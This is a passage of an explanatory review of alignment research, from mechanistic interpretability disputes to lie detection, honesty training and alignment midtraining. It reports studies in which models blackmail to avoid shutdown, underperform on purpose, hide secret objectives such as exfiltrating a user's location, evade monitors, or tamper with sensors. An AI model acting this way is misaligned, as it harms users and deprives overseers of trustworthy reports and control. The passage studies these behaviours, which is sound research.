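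### When researchers disagree about the same network

Causal interventions also help researchers choose between explanations. In 2023 two teams studied the same type of network on the same task and reached incompatible conclusions. The network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and must identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices together. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond a simple calculation of whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their explanation, neurons sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that put a certain object in a certain place, and the network combines these sets to rule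 out wrong answers.

Much of the evidence for the matrix explanation also fits the other one, including the pattern of scores the network gives to possible answers and the drop in performance when researchers delete the relevant neurons. Stander and colleagues therefore tested more specific predictions. On their account, a neuron detects whether two inputs cancel out, so flipping the sign of one input should make it fail, while flipping both should make no difference. Accuracy fell to 0% when they flipped one sign and stayed at 100% when they flipped both.

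They also changed how neurons respond when their inputs add up to less than zero. These neurons normally output zero in that case, which discards some of the information about whether the inputs cancelled. When the researchers made the neurons output the total without its minus sign instead, accuracy stayed at 100% and the network's remaining error shrank. Their explanation, unlike the matrix explanation, predicts this odd result, so the intervention separates the two explanations the way a separating case separates two concepts.

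Even the explanation that passed these tests was incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and used it to combine parts of the two explanations. They also proposed a stricter standard. Researchers who understand a network should be able to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for it faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, three times faster than by trying every pair. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

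More recently, researchers have disputed whether trained networks learn both the Clock and the Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed two networks that Zhong's team had released, one described as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. They examined groups of neurons together and found the disc-shaped arrangement expected of a Pizza in both networks. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable by their measures across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock could work in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which shares several authors with that paper, had already described both types as versions of one more abstract method.

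Both sides agree that these networks place numbers on circles and combine them with trigonometric functions, so they disagree partly about how much detail an explanation should include. But Zhong and colleagues presented the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms, with several measurements to tell them apart, and other researchers accepted the distinction for two years.

### Arithmetic in large language models

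Large language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. A helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the answer, using a version of the Clock. Their causal interventions indicated that the helix plays a strong part in addition and subtraction.

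Vafa and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others, who concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules rather than a single method. The two findings may be partly compatible, because an intervention can show that a model uses the helix without ruling out that it uses other methods too. The dispute over the Clock in one-layer networks is another reason to be cautious about claims to have found it in models with billions of weights. Stander and colleagues could test every possible input to a small network, on a problem that mathematicians understand thoroughly, and still found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident in their conclusions.

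## Does training a model on honesty teach it what a lie is?

Researchers who train a network to add know the right answer to every sum. To train one to be honest, they would need to know what the model believes, but they usually have only people's judgements about what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates what could go wrong with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controlling the building's devices predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

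To predict the video correctly, the system must have information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

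Two very different reporters would get every training question right. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports where it is. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a robbery leaves no trace on the video, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. As in the earlier example of the mistaken grader, training cases that people judge correctly do not favour either reporter, and cases that people misjudge favour the simulator.

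Christiano and colleagues offer this as a counterexample. They think a network might well learn the translator, since the predictor has already computed what is happening, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. They therefore propose ways to favour the translator and then look for cases where they fail. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, because the translator's answers depend on facts that the video doesn't show. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would pass this test. It computes which situations a person would consider possible given the video, then picks one using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. Its answers vary, but they are no more accurate about where the diamond is.

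### Lie detectors trained on labelled lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to train language models to recognize their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to make models lie. In one setting, they told a model that it would be shut down and deleted if its chess rating rose too high, then asked it to choose between a winning move and a bad one. In another, they showed it examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star on a wrong one. The model often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Other models agreed with a user's mistake, or played a press officer who hides the reason for a product recall, a scenario from the benchmark by Ren and colleagues.

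Hopkins and colleagues began labeling lies much as Ren and colleagues had, by looking for answers given under pressure that contradicted the model's answer to a neutral question. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with full information about how each one had arisen, which changed about 25% of the labels.

The researchers then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a conversation and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained each detector on half of the types of lie and tested it on the other half. They measured performance by AUROC (another name for the AUC used for the pneumonia detectors), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer.

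AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more kinds of training data closed the gap. Larger models often did better without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers just asked it whether a conversation contained a lie.

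The detectors did carry over between lies that looked alike. A detector trained on false claims of inability in a task with text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreeing with the user or denying an ability.

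Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. If the star determined the choice, and a separate process then wrote the justification from the content of the question, the model was not concealing anything. The label "lie" would then depend on a fact that the model cannot reach, and training could not teach the model to report it. In support, they note that models without fine-tuning spotted lies better when asked about "the assistant" in a transcript than when asked about themselves. But they also suggest that this difference could arise because a model playing a role may avoid breaking character.

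The other two explanations draw on Smith and Chughtai (2025), who examine why deception detectors are hard to evaluate. Some of the labelled lies may have been reflexes. A stick insect passes for a twig without planning to deceive anyone, and a model unsure of an answer may switch to the user's view without planning to deceive either. In a setting that tested whether models favour statements presented as their own, GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels. The context may also have changed what the model believed. A model playing a press officer may hold different beliefs while it plays the part, in which case the contradiction with its earlier answer is not a lie.

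If many of the labelled lies were reflexes or role-play, the experiment is weak evidence about whether examples of lying can teach a model what a lie is, because too few of the examples were lies. The experiment also has a version of the human simulator problem, with GPT-5 in place of the human. The rule "whatever GPT-5 would call a lie" fits the training labels at least as well as the intended concept. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy cases that the annotator checked, but on only eight of ten factual lies and six of ten cases from games. Large models' excellent scores may partly reflect a match with GPT-5's labels rather than a grasp of the intended concept, since some prompts gave them nearly the same written definition of lying that GPT-5 had used.

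Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found similar problems in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave or keep secrets. For most of the families, there was only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might produce the sentence without holding either belief.

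Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers, and checked that the models also used the secret in new tasks where it was relevant. They scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths, so guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the 13 models trained to lie. A detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models that revealed their beliefs there.

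### Looking for truth without labels

If labels are the problem, one solution is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe using only the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They gave a language model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe read the model's internal activity and assigned each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training lowered this loss:

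L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This method, contrast-consistent search, answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also passed a test of whether it detects what is true or just what a model is about to say. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrong answers before each question, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on that model did not fall.

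Burns and colleagues argued that few other features inside a language model would satisfy the same consistency conditions as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, if h is 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for those that don't, a probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss exactly zero, so it does at least as well as a probe for truth.

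The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training would find one. To test what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to tell whether a review was positive, but their accuracy at this fell to 50%, which is chance. Many instead identified the added word every time. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

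In a third test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and nearly half of them gave Alice's wrong answer about new companies while doing well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their probes found Alice's beliefs. A probe that only detected whether her verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt would have given the same results in the film review test. They do expect other people's beliefs to remain a problem for better methods. Tracking what different groups believe would help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are mostly consistent too. The researchers call this speculation, but adding more consistency conditions would not obviously exclude a probe that detects what some imagined person thinks.

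### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap fine-tuning tries to reduce deception without labels for truth or lies, by training a model to process inputs about itself and inputs about someone else in a similar way. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested it with a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one, which both the model and Bob want to steal. Bob asks which room the expensive object is in, and the researchers count it as deception if the model recommends the room with the cheap one.

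The training data consisted of pairs of unfinished prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. After training made Mistral 7B respond more similarly to the two prompts, its rate of deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. In a revised version of the paper, with somewhat different prompts and training, Carauleanu and colleagues report a fall from 73.6% to 17.3% for the same model. Two larger models both started at 100% and fell to 9.4% and 2.7%. Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect.

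The tests rule out several other explanations. The models had not memorized particular rooms or objects, because the test used new ones. They still distinguished themselves from Bob, because when he had last seen an object somewhere else, they could say where he thought it was with 95.2% to 100% accuracy. The two larger models were not choosing at random, because that would produce deceptive answers about half the time. Random choice is harder to rule out for Mistral in a new scenario about finding a key to escape, where its deceptive answers fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%.

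The model may instead have learned the rule "recommend the room with the valuable object". A thief would recommend that room to himself, so a model trained to treat Bob the same way will recommend it to Bob, which in this story is also the honest answer. Researchers could separate this rule from honesty by having Bob ask where the cheap object is. The variants of the story changed the burglar's name and the wording of the goal and the question, but the honest answer was always the room with the expensive object. The escape story and another about a treasure hunt seem to have the same structure.

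Carauleanu and colleagues also tested simple agents that move around a plane, where one agent could earn reward by luring another towards a false goal. They trained the first agent to have similar internal activity whether or not the other was nearby, and it stopped luring the other away. An agent that had only learned to ignore the other would also head straight for the true goal.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Some critics object that the method just trains in another good habit, which a system that can reflect on its goals might discard. Defenders reply that it changes a model's internal activity instead of rewarding its outward behaviour. This reply fits the revised experiments better than the original experiment, where the fall from 95.2% to 15.9% came from training the model's output probabilities to match.

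### Training models to admit mistakes

The most successful of these methods is self-report fine-tuning, which *Spilling the Beans* introduced. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The assistant gave a false answer in half of them, and in all of them it then correctly said whether its answer had been true. The training data contained no secrets and no instructions to hide anything.

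The test conversations were very different. The model carried out tasks of 20 to 150 turns while also pursuing a second objective that it had been told to keep confidential. When planning a day trip, for example, it had to keep sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal and scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model admits most real secrets and seldom confesses to imaginary ones. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the secret's details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none.

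The researchers tested several rival concepts that the model might have learned. A model that had learned to confess to everything would have confessed even when it had no secret, but this happened in at most 1% of cases. A model that had learned to offer any plausible confession should have offered a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could mention if pressed, instead of the real secret. On three of the four tasks, adding a decoy did not significantly reduce how much of the real secret the model revealed. The experiment with questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong also indicated that admissions had to match what the model apparently believed.

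The researchers could not rule out another explanation, that the model learned to disobey the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. Confessing required the model to break an instruction, and the fine-tuning made it somewhat less obedient in general. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% after it. The researchers think this disobedience probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. They recommend tests in which honesty doesn't require disobedience.

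The success also depended on training GPT-4.1 to give the false answers as well as to admit them, which the phrase "training on honesty" does not suggest. When the researchers trained it only to admit false answers that were already in the conversation, it no longer revealed any details of its secrets. Instructing the model to answer falsely during training brought back some of the effect. In a separate test, training GPT-4.1 only to give false answers lowered the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that training on admissions has wider effects after training on false answers because there is more to correct, but this is only a proposed explanation.

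The training changed what the model said under questioning but little else. The model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before and evaded a monitor as often. This result could support a plan that needs a truthful answer to a direct question, but not one that needs a model with honest aims.

### What the successes and the failures tested

Self-report fine-tuning had an easier task than the lie detectors. The secret was written in GPT-4.1's instructions, so the training only had to get the model to repeat it. The detectors had to tell a lie from an honest mistake, sometimes based on causes the model may have had no access to. The labels also differed. In *Spilling the Beans*, the researchers knew which answers were false and which conversations contained a secret, while Hopkins and colleagues had to infer what a model believed from its answer to a neutral question.

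The difference between recognizing a lie and being willing to admit one may explain much of the contrast. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers raised a measure of honesty from 27% to 65% with general honesty training. Models trained to lie could also often identify their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. If a model can already recognize many of its lies, honesty training could work by teaching it to use that ability, without teaching it what a lie is.

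*Spilling the Beans* did not test self-reports about objectives that the model had acquired through training, which matter most to developers looking for unintended goals. A model might pursue such a goal without being able to describe it. Anthropic has tested self-reports on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a covert political loyalty, and each trained not to confess. Such tests need a model that answers accurately when it has nothing to hide. But Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which many of the older test models are built on, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar misconduct on 17% to 27% of their questions before anyone had trained it to have a secret.

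## Does teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour make it act on them?

A set of example answers can fit several principles, so some developers now also train their models on the principles and the reasons for them. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. In alignment midtraining, developers use a language model to write many articles, stories and reports about such a document. They then train a pretrained model on this material before showing it any example conversations. The claim is that a model that has learned why it should behave well will do so even in situations its examples didn't cover.

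### Refusals, reasons and advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In one version, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

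The researchers began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations similar to those in the tests. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new transcripts by instructing the AI to, for example, think carefully about its role and follow established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The AI also resisted temptation in the new transcripts, but it discussed its ethics and values more often. Training on the best set of new transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

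A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked just as well. It consists of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one, someone who protects a power grid from hackers asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without a person's approval. The model trained on this dataset also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour.

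Training on near-copies of the tests had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned a shortcut.

These results are strong evidence that the content of an example matters as well as the action it ends in, but weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice dataset to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. But rewriting an answer can change the advice as well as the reasons for it. The transcripts about temptation allow a fairer comparison, since the AI does the right thing in all of them. Even there,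 a sample transcript made without the extra instruction includes a brief reason, that sabotage would compromise the AI's integrity. The datasets therefore differ in the amount and kind of ethical reasoning they contain.

"Reasoning" here means the explanation the model writes in its answer, which suggests another account of what training taught. The model may have learned to write about the ethics of a situation before it acts, and this writing may then lead it to a decent choice. After training on advice, the model did respond to the Kyle scenario by listing its options and rejecting blackmail on principle. This would be a useful habit, but it might fail on tasks that leave no room for deliberation. Researchers could check by making the model act without writing anything first.

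Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They argue that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned in pretraining and treats the prompt as the opening of a drama about an AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Later stories also described the characters' reasons and state of mind, but the researchers concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

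### Reciting the constitution and following it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, which does not directly mention the test scenarios. Training on a large set of these documents, combined with stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

A model might memorize the constitution and recite it without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

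The correlation fits that conclusion, but it could have another explanation. Training on more documents also means training on more descriptions of well-behaved AIs, which could reduce blackmail whether or not the model has absorbed the constitution's principles. A sharper test would be to change one principle in the documents and check whether the model's actions change to match.

When Kutasov and colleagues asked the models "what does Claude think", the answers differed from those to "what do you think". The difference remained after fine-tuning on high-quality answers, and it also appears in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the character called Claude. If so, a model can learn which values Claude is supposed to have without presenting them as its own.

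### The same examples with different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that keeps the examples fixed and changes only the reasons. The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining an assistant's preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses these preferences. The conversations fit both explanations equally well. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

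The documents might have had this effect without the cheese. A model trained on thousands of pages in praise of affordability may come to favour affordable art anyway. Li and colleagues found that documents alone did less than documents and cheese together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much more the documents did when the cheese conversations followed:

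extra effect = [T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

Here T is the strength of a trait, such as pro-American opinion. Suppose a model takes pro-American positions 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with only the documents, 35% with only the cheese training, and 75% with both. The documents add 40 percentage points when the cheese training follows and 20 when it does not, so the extra effect is 20 points.

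Of the twelve measurements, across six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an extra effect of 0.16 for pro-American values but no sign of one for affordability. Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data and scoring code, so their version may differ in ways that matter. Still, the cheese result seems to depend heavily on the model.

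Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, in which a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Midtraining on documents about this spec, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, cut it to 48% and 14% respectively. With enough examples, however, fine-tuning alone did as well on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. Part of the benefit of midtraining may therefore be that it reduces the number of examples needed.

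Li and colleagues wrote three specs based on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one instead added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. The researchers also measured how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this rate fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. This is the most direct evidence that giving reasons has an effect that adding more rules does not, though it covers only one kind of failure in two related models.

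### Crews, a charter and a price

Baines and colleagues set their main test in an invented world to limit the influence of what models learn in pretraining. The model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages, and it might have either of two motives. One is to follow a document called the Charter, under which a crew qualifies only if it has enough skill for the voyage, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for breaking ties. Price is not a factor. The other motive, called Coin, is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

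In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and charges 40 coins to set out, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its speciality, for a total of 405. The other four crews have skills of 2 or 3 and charge at least 510. Kest is both the most skilled and the cheapest, so it is the right choice under both motives. If Kest charged 200 coins to set out, its total would be 565, and the example would become a separating case, in which the two motives lead to different choices.

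The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter. After some general training in following instructions, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments that, like Kest's, fitted both motives. When the two motives favoured different crews, the model chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about Coin chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and a copy trained on unrelated documents followed the Charter 37% of the time. Documents can therefore affect which motive a model acts on when its fine-tuning examples fit both.

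The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with separating cases in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew. The model trained on the Charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and even with a billion tokens of midtraining, the figure was 17%. In the reverse experiment, 164 Charter examples cut the Coin model's choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew, which it chose 38% of the time.

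A few fine-tuning examples could also have at least as much effect as a great many documents. Gemma 3 27B made the Charter choice 75% of the time after 190 million tokens of midtraining on the Charter, followed by ambiguous fine-tuning. A copy midtrained on unrelated documents reached 85% when 164 of its fine-tuning examples were separating cases that favoured the Charter.

Only the separating cases in the fine-tuning data are evidence about which motive is wanted, as in the example of the mistaken grader. Sensitivity to such cases also helped the CoinRun agents learn to pursue the coin. The clerk arguably did what it should, since the most direct evidence about its job favoured Coin. But developers want midtraining to make up for flaws in their fine-tuning examples, and few could promise that less than 2% of those examples reward the wrong motive.

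Interviewing the models did not reveal the change. Baines and colleagues quizzed them about the Charter, asked how they would pick a crew, and described everyday choices between following a rule and saving money. The model that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time gave very similar answers. Both knew the rules and were about equally likely to say they would put rules before profit. A developer who relied on interviews would have concluded that the two models had the same motive.

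### Rules without examples

Developers hope midtraining will extend good behaviour to situations for which they have no examples. Seven of the Charter's rules can decide which crew gets a job. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the Charter, but only five of those rules ever affected the choice. The models learned the five rules almost perfectly, with or without training on documents about the Charter. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 53% of the time after training on the Charter documents and 19% after training on unrelated ones. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

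Even this modest gain depended partly on the documents' worked examples of the two missing rules. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate experiment, they replaced the worked examples of every rule in the documents used to train Gemma 3 12B, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous assignments. The usual documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, but those with general descriptions instead of examples raised them only to 37%.

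Fine-tuning can also undo some of what models learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of its new rules and left out four others. GLM-4.5-Air applied the omitted rules in about 75% of problems designed to test them before fine-tuning, and in about 50% afterwards.

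These experiments test rules more than reasons. A model that understood the Charter as a way to share work fairly might guess that a crew with many postponed turns should go first, but it could not work out that the weekly limit is three runs. By contrast, someone who cares about other people needs no specific rule against blackmail. The fine-tuning examples also usually gave only the chosen crew's name, while Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from answers that included an explanation. Baines and colleagues tried adding phrases that credited the Charter, with little effect, but these were stock phrases that explained very little.

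Their repeat of Li and colleagues' experiment with email agents was a fairer test of teaching reasons, and it confirmed the main result. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time after midtraining and fine-tuning, compared with 44% after fine-tuning alone. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples went against the spec, the rates rose to 31% with midtraining and 65% without it. When 20% did, the midtrained model misbehaved 67% of the time, the same as a model with neither kind of training. Midtraining on reasons therefore reduced the harm from bad examples but did not prevent it.

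Li and colleagues reported that a midtrained model was more resistant to bad examples. But Baines and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment already misbehaved about 50% of the time before any bad examples, so it had less room to get worse. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues reported a misbehaviour rate of 5% for what should have been the same condition.

### What later training rewards

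Whether the effects of midtraining survive reinforcement learning seems to depend on what the reinforcement learning rewards. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model with rewards for harmless behaviour, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted, but the rewards and the documents favoured the same conduct. They do not claim that midtraining would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

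Baines and colleagues used rewards that fitted both the Charter and Coin. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, a Gemma 4 model midtrained on the Charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one trained on unrelated documents, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. When the Charter model could reason first, it often discussed the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

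OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers took a model similar to o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens about AIs that make good choices and another on the same amount about AIs that make bad ones, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. They differed as expected on questions similar to the documents, but not consistently in more realistic chats or in tasks where the model acts as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad choices did better.

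The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AIs in them chose. They also warn that such training might make a model better at recognizing tests rather than better behaved. The documents described individual decisions, including why the AI avoided the alternative, but didn't teach a spec and its principles, so the result is stronger evidence against midtraining on stories than against teaching reasons.

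Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. Good behaviour can evidently transfer without a separate stage of training on principles.

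### How much of the claim survives

The experiments by Kutasov, Li and Baines and their colleagues support the claim that training on principles can improve a model's behaviour in new situations, especially when later examples and rewards agree with those principles. They give much less support to the claim that the model has adopted the principles as goals. Training on 164 examples was enough to make a model abandon the principles while it continued to endorse them in conversation, which should not have happened if they were its goals. None of the three teams changed a model's internal activity to test whether its knowledge of the principles caused its choices.

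The negative results have limits too. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once per condition, on a few model families and mainly in one simple setting. They based their methods on what companies have published, and they expect leading developers to have more effective ones. Anthropic has used the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests. But it changed several parts of its training at once, and Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

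In October 2026, OpenAI also reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new ways to train models on these values and will share results later. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI has therefore described the behaviour it wants but has not yet published evidence that the new training produces it.

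The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations favour the same response. Such examples don't show what the Spec requires in hard cases. They have the same weakness as the assignments that suited both the Charter and Coin, and a model trained on them would still need examples in which the values conflict.

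## Does training with reward make a model seek reward?

Pessimists about AI often claim that a model trained with reward will come to want reward, and may eventually deceive people or seize power to get more of it. This is a claim about the model's goal, as is the claim that a model has honest aims.

### Turner's case against the claim

In "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner sets a strict test for whether an agent pursues reward. The agent must reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent.

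The argument starts from the policy-gradient update, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash, so training strengthens habits such as reaching for trash that comes into view. If the network computes nothing about the button, it has no habit of pursuing the button for training to strengthen.

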